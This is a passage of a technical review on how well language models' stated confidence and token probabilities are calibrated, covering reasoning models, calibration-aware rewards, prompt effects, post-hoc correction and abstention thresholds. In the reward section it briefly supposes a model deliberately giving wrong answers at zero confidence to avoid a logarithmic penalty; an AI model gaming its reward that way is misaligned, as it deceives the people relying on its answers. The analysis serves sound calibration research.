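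In the three exceptions, the chat model had the better AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that chat models tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was among the options and 85% when they had to pick the nearest one. They call this an unearned advantage, but the absence of the model's answer from the options is a good reason for lower confidence, and a user would want the score to reflect it.

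To see when the improvement happens, the researchers made the model answer at the start of each reasoning chain and after cutting the chain at ten evenly spaced points. The reasoning models' stated confidence generally became better calibrated as the chain went on. The chat models showed no such trend, and their Brier score on NonambigQA was best with no reasoning.

They then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's chains before the model stated its confidence.

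| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking did the most harm. The remaining chain led straight to the answer, and ECE was slightly worse than with no chain. Removing the hedging phrases made the model state a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, which hurt calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

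These results fit the Amazon experiments well. In both cases, the tokens after the reasoning chain seem to depend heavily on its text. The answer token repeats the chain's conclusion, which is usually unambiguous, whereas the stated confidence can reflect how much difficulty the model had reaching that conclusion, though there is little to reflect if the chain shows no difficulty.

### Why step-by-step prompting did not help in 2023

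The 2023 results of Tian and colleagues are less negative than their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning does not improve stated confidence. GPT-3.5 reasoned and answered in one turn, then stated its confidence in the next. Asking for confidence in a separate turn itself worsened calibration. Compared with the two-turn prompt without reasoning, reasoning slightly lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on all three question sets, by 0.012 to 0.021.

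Even so, the benefit was far smaller than the one Yoon and colleagues found, probably because the kind of reasoning was different. A 2023 chat model asked to think step by step usually writes a short argument for one answer, much like the reasoning chains from which GPT-4.1 had removed the alternatives. Tian and colleagues got their large improvements by asking for several guesses, which also makes a model consider alternatives.

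Yoon and colleagues produced the effect in chat models too. When they put three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning chains in the prompt as examples, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Adding "Wait," to the end of reasoning models' chains to make them continue brought no reliable further gain, so more text alone is not enough.

### Where reasoning models remain overconfident

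Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared models with ordinary chat training, models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. The table includes one question set where reasoning helps (GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science) and one where it mostly doesn't (SimpleQA, short questions about obscure facts).

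| Model | Training | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 39.4% | 0.411 | 5.3% | 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 62.6% | 0.217 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 63.6% | 0.174 | 6.8% | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 48.5% | 0.354 | 21.4% | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 68.7% | 0.082 | 29.7% | 0.324 |

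On science, mathematics and logic, ECE fell at each stage. Higher accuracy explains much of this drop, which Zeng and colleagues read as better alignment between confidence and correctness. On GPQA, accuracy rose but average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, hardly moved. It was 0.81 for the Qwen chat model, 0.84 after imitation and 0.81 after reinforcement learning. Only DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence was clearly lower than its chat counterpart's (0.77 against 0.84). However, confidence did become better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC on GPQA was 0.798 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compared with 0.603 for the Qwen chat model.

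On SimpleQA, the model trained by imitation was worse calibrated than the chat model, and reinforcement learning only brought it back to the chat model's level. The 14-billion-parameter models did worse after both kinds of training. AUROC stayed near 0.61 for all the 32-billion-parameter models.

The smaller reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On SimpleQA and a second factual set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76 questions and Skywork 63, compared with 2,492 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. This affects the ECE figures, because Zeng and colleagues calculated them only on questions that a model attempted, and the chat model had skipped many of the hardest. On questions that all three attempted, the gap was smaller, with an ECE of 0.591 for the chat model, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (after imitation) and 0.600 for Skywork (after reinforcement learning). On the questions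 that the chat model had declined, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 3.7% of the time, with an average stated confidence of about 75%.

This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who tested the same two models on factual questions and found the distilled model better calibrated. The difficulty of the questions can explain most of the difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely states a confidence below 55%. That does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but if it never went below 55% on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time, its ECE would be at least 0.48. The prompts also differed, since Yoon and colleagues made the model assess its confidence first.

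Asking a model for its confidence again after it has answered does not reliably improve calibration. When Zeng and colleagues had the models evaluate their confidence in a second turn, Skywork's ECE on competition mathematics fell from 0.183 to 0.076, but DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551.

### Rewarding calibration as well as correctness

Ordinary reasoning training gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) change the reward. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

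$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of that one answer.

| Answer and stated confidence | Reward for correctness alone | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right, 30% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, 30% | 0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 90% | 0 | −0.81 |

If the reward includes a squared-error penalty on stated confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at 90% confidence as at 30%. A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize a wrong answer at either confidence level, and it doesn't penalize guessing.

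It is not obvious that a model trained this way will still try to be right, because it could avoid the penalty by giving answers that are certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the confidence $q$ equals $p$. It is then $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right get a higher reward. This depends on the penalty being bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0.

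Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the supporting paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. The table compares the resulting signals on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Signal | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
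|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence, correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer token probability, correctness reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, correctness reward | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, reward with Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, against 63.0% without it). After training for correctness alone, accuracy plus ECE comes to 1.00 on both HotpotQA and the other sets, so the model's stated confidence was near 100% every time. The average probability of its answer tokens was also about 0.99, yet that score separated correct from incorrect HotpotQA answers better than any other signal in the table. On mathematics, where a finished derivation usually determines the answer, its AUROC was only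 0.52.

These results are less favourable to correctness rewards than Zeng and colleagues' results, where reinforcement learning after imitation reduced ECE further. Differences in the reasoning chains may explain this. Skywork started from a model that already wrote long chains in which it often reconsidered earlier steps, while Damani and colleagues' model started as a base model and averaged only 92 tokens per HotpotQA reply after training for correctness.

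The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip its analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. On those questions, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that totalled more than 100%.

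### Why the starting habit matters

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the numbers that a model actually writes during training, and reasoning models rarely write low ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues show what this does to the size of each training step. If the model writes the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for that number, the gradient for its logit is

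$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might write. A good number with a small $\pi_i$ gets a small push.

Suppose a type of question has a 40% chance of a right answer, and the model writes "95" with probability 0.99 and "40" with probability 0.01. The expected penalty is 0.54 for "95" and only 0.24 for "40", but the gradient toward "40" is just 0.003. If the model wrote both equally often, the gradient would be 0.076, about 25 times as large. Sampling makes this worse, because in a batch of 16 replies to one question there is an 85% chance that "40" never appears, and training then gets no direct evidence that "40" has the lower expected penalty.

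After Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its confidence responded only weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, which adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each training question and give each reply a target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.40, so the right replies get a target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20. The average target is still 0.40. Each target combines the two quantities that *CALIBER* separates, one about the question and one about the individual answer.

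Since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of replies for each target value, so the model trains on the whole scale. It learns the confidence from every reply but the reasoning only from correct replies, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | General questions ECE | General questions AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
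| Untrained | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier-term reward alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier-term reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The models were trained only on mathematics, so the general questions test how well the training carries over. Combining CalibSFT with the confidence reward gave the best results on every measure and raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points on both groups of questions compared with the reward alone. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC when combined with four other confidence rewards. Used alone, it ranked general questions less accurately than the untrained model did, so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

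The narrow starting range makes improvement harder but does not prevent it entirely. Wang, Luo and colleagues emphasise that AUROC did not rise while they trained with the Brier-term reward, but the finished model's AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks was well above the untrained model's, even without CalibSFT.

### What is known about frontier models

None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. The largest reasoning model tested was DeepSeek-R1, and the training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI comparison in which o1, the company's early reasoning model, was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined to answer more often. The smaller open models showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that reasoning training does not inevitably make a model less likely to answer "I don't know."

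Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked recent model reports and found that developers publish little that would update this evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts, is a possible source for newer models because its evaluation also uses stated confidence to assess calibration. Its calibration results need to be read alongside accuracy, since an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more questions right, even if its stated confidence stays the same.

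## Comparing the signals and setting a threshold

Researchers have often compared token probabilities with stated confidence, with conflicting results. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in most of the chat models they tested. Ni, Bi and colleagues found in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) that token probabilities were generally a more accurate guide to what a model knows, if the user sets the cut-off with questions from the same field.

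### What each study compared

Token probabilities also did better in two studies from 2026. In preliminary experiments, Nikas and colleagues found them consistently better calibrated than stated confidence, so they used them in their main tests, which were mostly multiple choice. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

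| Study | Models and questions | Signal compared with stated confidence | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Five chat models, short factual answers | Frequency among ten sampled answers | Stated confidence, on calibration |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, five question sets | Agreement among five answers | Agreement, on AUROC |
| Ni and colleagues | Factual questions, common and less common | Average logprob of the answer's tokens | Token probability, with a tuned cut-off |
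| *Confidence Under the Hood* | Multiple choice | Probability of the option's token | Neither (it measured how far the two agree) |
| Xia and colleagues | 11 models, short factual answers | Answer likelihood | Answer likelihood, on ECE and AUROC |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models, four-option factual questions | Probability of the option's number | Token probability, on ranking |
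| Nikas and colleagues | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters, mostly multiple choice | Probability of the option's letter | Token probability, on calibration |

The entry for Xia and colleagues uses averages over their 11 models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, answer likelihood had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.15 and 0.64 for stated confidence. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, likelihood had an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for stated confidence.

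Part of the conflict comes from the baselines. For the closed models, Tian and colleagues measured how often an answer came up in ten samples, not token probabilities. Ni and colleagues did measure token probabilities, but their prompt asked the model only to mark its answer as certain or uncertain. A signal with two values produces many ties, which put verbalized confidence at a disadvantage in the comparison.

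Comparisons also differ in the prompt used to produce the probability-based score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reviews twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen such scores in total. Nine came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six from one that did. For four of the fifteen, the original paper didn't fully state the prompt, so Kim and Kang inferred it from the method. They chose the papers by hand, so the counts don't describe the whole field, but they raise the question of how much the prompt matters.

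### The same answer under different prompts

Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. They tested each model on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU), for a total of 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The main test gave the models no answer options.

Each model answered every question once, using Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. They measured token probability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

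Suppose the answer is "Paris". In the bare context, the user's message contains only the question and "Answer:", and the program computes the probability that the model's reply begins with "Paris". A second version puts "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply instead. In the original context, the user's message is the full prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:" followed by "Paris".

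| Signal, average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

A researcher who used the bare context would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers much better than token probability, but one who used the original context would conclude the opposite from the same answers and grades. Token probability had a higher AUROC in the original context than in the bare context in all 20 combinations.

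Context affects calibration, but this doesn't show up in the ECE column because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. In a typical combination, changing the context moved the gap between the two signals' ECEs by 0.287, nearly as much as the average size of the gap in the bare context (0.304). The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one. The higher figure is close to the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time, while the lower figure is the closer one for a model that is right 30% of the time. So the original context gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below.

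The signal with the lower ECE changed between the two contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the signal with the higher AUROC also changed in 8. These counts include only cases where the 95% interval for the gap between the signals excluded zero in both contexts. Without that condition, the AUROC count is 13.

The effect was at least as big in four larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and about the same when the prompt asked for confidence as a percentage. It was roughly half as big in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. But most of the base models often ignored the requested format, so many of their replies were unusable.

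### Which part of the prompt matters

Kim and Kang tested whether asking for a confidence makes the model assess its answer differently. They built up the prompt piece by piece, with "Guess:" always at the start of the reply. With only the question in the user's message, the AUROC of the token probability was 0.611. An instruction to give just a short guess raised it to 0.719, and the rest of the output format raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability barely changed it, to 0.757. The size of each step depends on the order in which they added the pieces, but the request for a probability never improved the ranking.

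The likely reason is that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the fact. If a chat model is asked for the capital of France with no instruction about length, it might well begin with "The capital of France is", so "Paris" gets a low probability as the first word even when the model is sure of the fact. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible removes much of the uncertainty about wording, so the probabilities then depend more on uncertainty about the fact.

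The multiple-choice version of the test fits this explanation. Even the simplest prompt included an instruction to reply with one letter, and the signal with the better AUROC never changed between contexts. The ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. Nikas and colleagues' multiple-choice result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the prompt than a free-text result would be.

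A model also tends to assign an answer a higher token probability under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question with a prompt that asked only for a short guess. Where the two answers differed, the model gave them nearly equal token probabilities in the bare context, but in the original context it gave the original answer a probability 0.318 higher. This is expected because the program picks the most probable token at each step, so an answer tends to have a high probability in the context where the model wrote it. A cut-off set on a model's own answers will therefore reject too many answers from another source.

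It seems best to measure the probability of a model's own answer in the prompt that produced it. When Kim and Kang repeated the test with the second set of answers, the AUROC was 0.775 in that prompt, 0.730 in the prompt that asks for a confidence, and 0.573 in the bare context.

Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's answer is a mistake. This raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 in the original context and from 0.568 to 0.617 in the bare one, because the reference answer brings in knowledge of the right answer, which a user doesn't have in practice.

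### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also varied the answer that the model rates. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. When they supplied the model's own answer this way, its stated confidence barely changed, so the method itself doesn't distort the figures much.

Stated confidence depended on how a correct answer was written. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main reference form than for the first alternative. Of the models' own correct answers, 77% matched the reference form and 18% matched the alternative.

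Confidence depended much less on whether the answer was correct. On average, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two scored the same in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing the reference form of the answer with the first alternative reversed the average difference, putting the wrong answer 0.019 ahead. The models could still reject an absurd answer, giving an average confidence of 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question.

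On questions that a model had answered incorrectly, it assigned its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The models may simply rate an answer higher when it resembles what they would have written.

A score that mostly reflects how hard a question looks can still rank answers to different questions fairly well, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers. But because stated confidence mostly reflects apparent difficulty, it is a poor tool for checking answers from another source.

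### Limits of the experiment and what to report

Kim and Kang's main models had at most 9 billion parameters, and all the models gave short answers in English without reasoning first. They graded answers by matching text and used one prompt for stated confidence, with a percentage version as a check. Closed models and long answers remain untested. The figures don't apply to reasoning models, whose chains of reasoning push the answer's probability close to 1.

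The table shows how much each measurement choice changed the gap between the two signals. The figures for the grading rule exclude TruthfulQA, where almost no answer matches a reference exactly.

| Choice | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original context instead of bare context | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact match instead of lenient grading, bare context | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Exact match instead of lenient grading, original context | 0.005 | 0.027 |
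| First token instead of geometric mean, bare context | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| First token instead of geometric mean, original context | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Another estimator of calibration error, either context | 0.027 or less | none |

Stricter grading affects the comparison in the bare context because it lowers measured accuracy. Token probabilities there are mostly below accuracy and stated confidences mostly above it, so lower accuracy improves the calibration of token probabilities and worsens that of stated confidences. In the original context, both signals are too high, so lower accuracy worsens both equally. The choice of bins can change an ECE considerably, but it made little difference to which signal had the lower ECE. For eight combinations, the signal with the lower ECE differed between the two contexts at every number of bins from 5 to 50.

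Kim and Kang's checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answer;
- the full prompt in which they read the token probability, including the chat template and the place where the answer starts;
- that the token probability and the grade both belong to the model's own answer;
- how they combined the token probabilities;
- the grading rule and the answer format;
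- AUROC or another ranking measure as well as ECE, with the ECE estimator and its bins;
- an interval for the gap between the signals, computed on the same answers;
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied.

One recommendation is to call one signal better than the other only if the 95% interval for the gap between them excludes zero in both contexts compared. A study that measures token probabilities in a single context can't apply this rule, so its conclusion may hold only for that context.

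### When only the wording changes

Xia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about prompts. They worded the instruction ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much the confidence varied when the answer's meaning stayed the same. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation, so 1 means no variation. On SciQ, the score was 0.94 for answer likelihood, 0.95 for P(True) and 0.99 for stated confidence.

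The two results are compatible. Every version of Xia and colleagues' prompt told the model to give only the answer, whereas most of the change in Kim and Kang's experiment came from leaving out such an instruction. Paraphrasing an instruction appears fairly safe, but adding or removing one is not.

Stated confidence is highly robust partly because it varies little in any situation. Xia and colleagues also measured how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On PopQA, this gap was 0.07 for stated confidence, 0.20 for likelihood and 0.25 for P(True).

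Robustness and the difference between meanings both depend on the scale of the scores as well as their quality. When Xia and colleagues applied a correction that compresses the likelihoods without reordering them, robustness on SciQ rose from 0.94 to 0.99 and the difference between meanings fell from 0.17 to 0.04. No method came first on every measure, and P(IK), which had the best average rank, can't distinguish two answers to the same question.

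### Correcting a signal on held-out questions

A user can correct a badly calibrated signal with a few hundred graded answers. A program fits a function from the old confidence to a new one, and the user then checks it on other questions. Temperature scaling is the simplest such function. Platt scaling adds a second setting. For a confidence $c$,

$$\hat c = \sigma\Bigl(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\Bigr)$$

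where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the program chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the grades. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1.79$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.6. A stated confidence of exactly 100% needs replacing with something slightly lower, such as 99.5%, because the logarithm is otherwise infinite.

Temperature scaling of a single confidence is the same formula with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Without $b$, it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that if a model always states a confidence above 0.5 and is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling must therefore exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy.

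Temperature scaling can't move a stated confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model always states a confidence above 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore can't fall below 0.5 minus its accuracy. Shen tested the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice sets, TruthfulQA and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set ended up near this limit after temperature scaling. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its limit was 0.276. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.631 to 0.283, while Platt scaling, which can move confidence below 0.5, reduced it to 0.060.

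Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected confidence never decreases as the stated confidence rises. It replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, and averages the accuracy of neighbouring levels where it falls as confidence rises. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 80%, 90% and 95% equally often, and its answers are correct 55%, 65% and 60% of the time, respectively. The corrected values are 55% for the first level and 62.5% for the other two.

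Kumaran and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models chose one of ten confidence classes, and the researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 questions and applied it to 1,000 others. ECE fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. This is not hard to achieve with only ten possible values and 1,000 graded answers, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

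A correction fitted in one setting can do harm in another. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to token probabilities in one context and applied them in the other. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average depending on the method and direction. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The correction therefore needs to be fitted again when the prompt or the type of question changes.

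### Why a correction can't improve the ranking

A function $g$ is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. For any two answers,

$$g(c_i) > g(c_j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c_i > c_j$$

AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so applying $g$ to every confidence can't change it. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever $a$ is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations. In Xia and colleagues' results, Platt scaling left the AUROC of answer likelihood unchanged at 0.68 on SciQ and 0.84 on PopQA.

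Shen proves the same for deferral, where a system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. For every threshold on the corrected scale, some threshold on the original scale keeps exactly the same answers. Correction therefore helps the user find the right threshold, but it doesn't change which combinations of error rate and share of questions answered are possible.

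Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, because it maps some different values to the same one. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

A signal can therefore have a low ECE after correction and still be nearly useless for finding errors. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions right and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as a second signal or the question's topic. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 85% of the time on trivia and 55% of the time on law, fitting a separate correction for each topic will change the ranking of the combined answers.

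### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8, so the system should answer above 0.8 and abstain below it. More generally, if a right answer earns $b$, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining earns $a$, the system should answer when

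$$p > \frac{a + c}{b + c}$$

If abstaining means paying a person half a point to answer, then $a = -0.5$ and the threshold in the example falls to 0.7.

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a signal gives 0.9 to a group of answers of which 60% are right. The system answers because its estimated score is 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 points per question. Its actual average is 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1.0, so it loses 1,000 points over 1,000 answers, whereas abstaining would have scored 0. A correction that turns 0.9 into 0.6 prevents the loss. Underconfidence also lowers the score, though by less here. A signal that gives 0.7 to answers of which 90% are right makes the system abstain and forgo an average of 0.5 points per question.

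Once a signal is calibrated, the system's best possible score depends on how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and their confidence signals both have an ECE of 0. The first has a confidence of 0.6 for every answer, so it always abstains and scores 0. The second has a confidence of 0.95 for half its answers and 0.25 for the rest. It answers only the questions where its confidence is 0.95 and earns an average of 0.75 points on each, which is 0.375 points per question overall.

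### Keeping errors within a limit

Some users set a maximum error rate rather than a penalty for each error. This changes the threshold because the limit applies to the average over all answers given, so answers at 0.95 confidence can make up for others at 0.70. Under a limit of 20% errors, Shen's method set a threshold of 0.702 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TruthfulQA. With the penalties above, an answer at 0.702 would lose about half a point on average, even though the limit allows it.

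The error rate on held-out questions is only an estimate, so Shen's method uses an upper bound. The program counts the errors among held-out answers above a threshold, then finds the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely, so the program divides the 5% by the number of thresholds it tries. The bound then holds with 95% confidence if future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones.

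This guarantee requires a lot of data. With 200 held-out questions and 20 candidate thresholds, a system that answers every question can make at most about 24 errors (12%) to meet a 20% error limit, and at most about 8 errors (4%) to meet a 10% limit.

Only three of Shen's 22 combinations met the 20% limit, and none met 10%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could answer 99.8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions with an error rate of 8.1%, and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions with an error rate of 14.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version could answer 93.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions with an error rate of 10.8%. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate on ARC-Challenge than the smaller Qwen model but had no usable threshold. Raising the threshold didn't help because Gemma's AUROC was near random, and chance in a sample of 200 may account for the rest of the difference between the two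 models' results.

Thresholds also failed to transfer between question sets. Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA for five models, and all five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A developer could skip the threshold and let the model decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues studied how models make this choice on four-option questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining and told GPT-4o to be careful, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

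Under the scoring in the example, GPT-4o would have averaged −0.82 points per question without the option to abstain and −0.24 with it. Even with the option, only 69.1% of the answers it gave were right, so it would have scored higher by never answering. The prompt didn't mention this scoring, so GPT-4o wasn't failing to follow instructions.

A threshold in the program's code is more predictable than one stated in the prompt, which worked only loosely when Kumaran and colleagues tested it. They told models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1.1 points. When GPT-4o's token probability was 80% after temperature scaling, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained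 on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases of the prompt to find one that worked well.

The study also found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for token probability and question difficulty. This was true of all four models, with or without isotonic correction. The two signals were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so stated confidence isn't just a noisier copy of token probability. Because this result concerns abstention rather than correctness, it doesn't show whether adding stated confidence to token probability would find more errors. A developer can test that by fitting a model that predicts correctness from both signals.

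### A short test

A developer with access to more than one signal can compare them in an afternoon, apart from the grading.

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the grading rule as the finished product will use them.
2. Collect several hundred questions from real use, grade the model's answers, and split the questions at random into two halves.
3. Record every available signal for the same answers. Read token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, and store them as logprobs to avoid rounding.
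4. On the first half, compute the AUROC and the number of distinct values for each signal. To get an interval for the difference between two signals, draw questions at random with replacement a few thousand times and recompute both AUROCs on each draw.
5. Fit a Platt correction to each promising signal on the first half, and calculate the threshold from the costs of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Use the first half to choose one signal.
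6. Apply the correction and the threshold to the second half, once. Compare the average score per question with the scores for always answering and never answering, and check the ECE and the Brier score there too.
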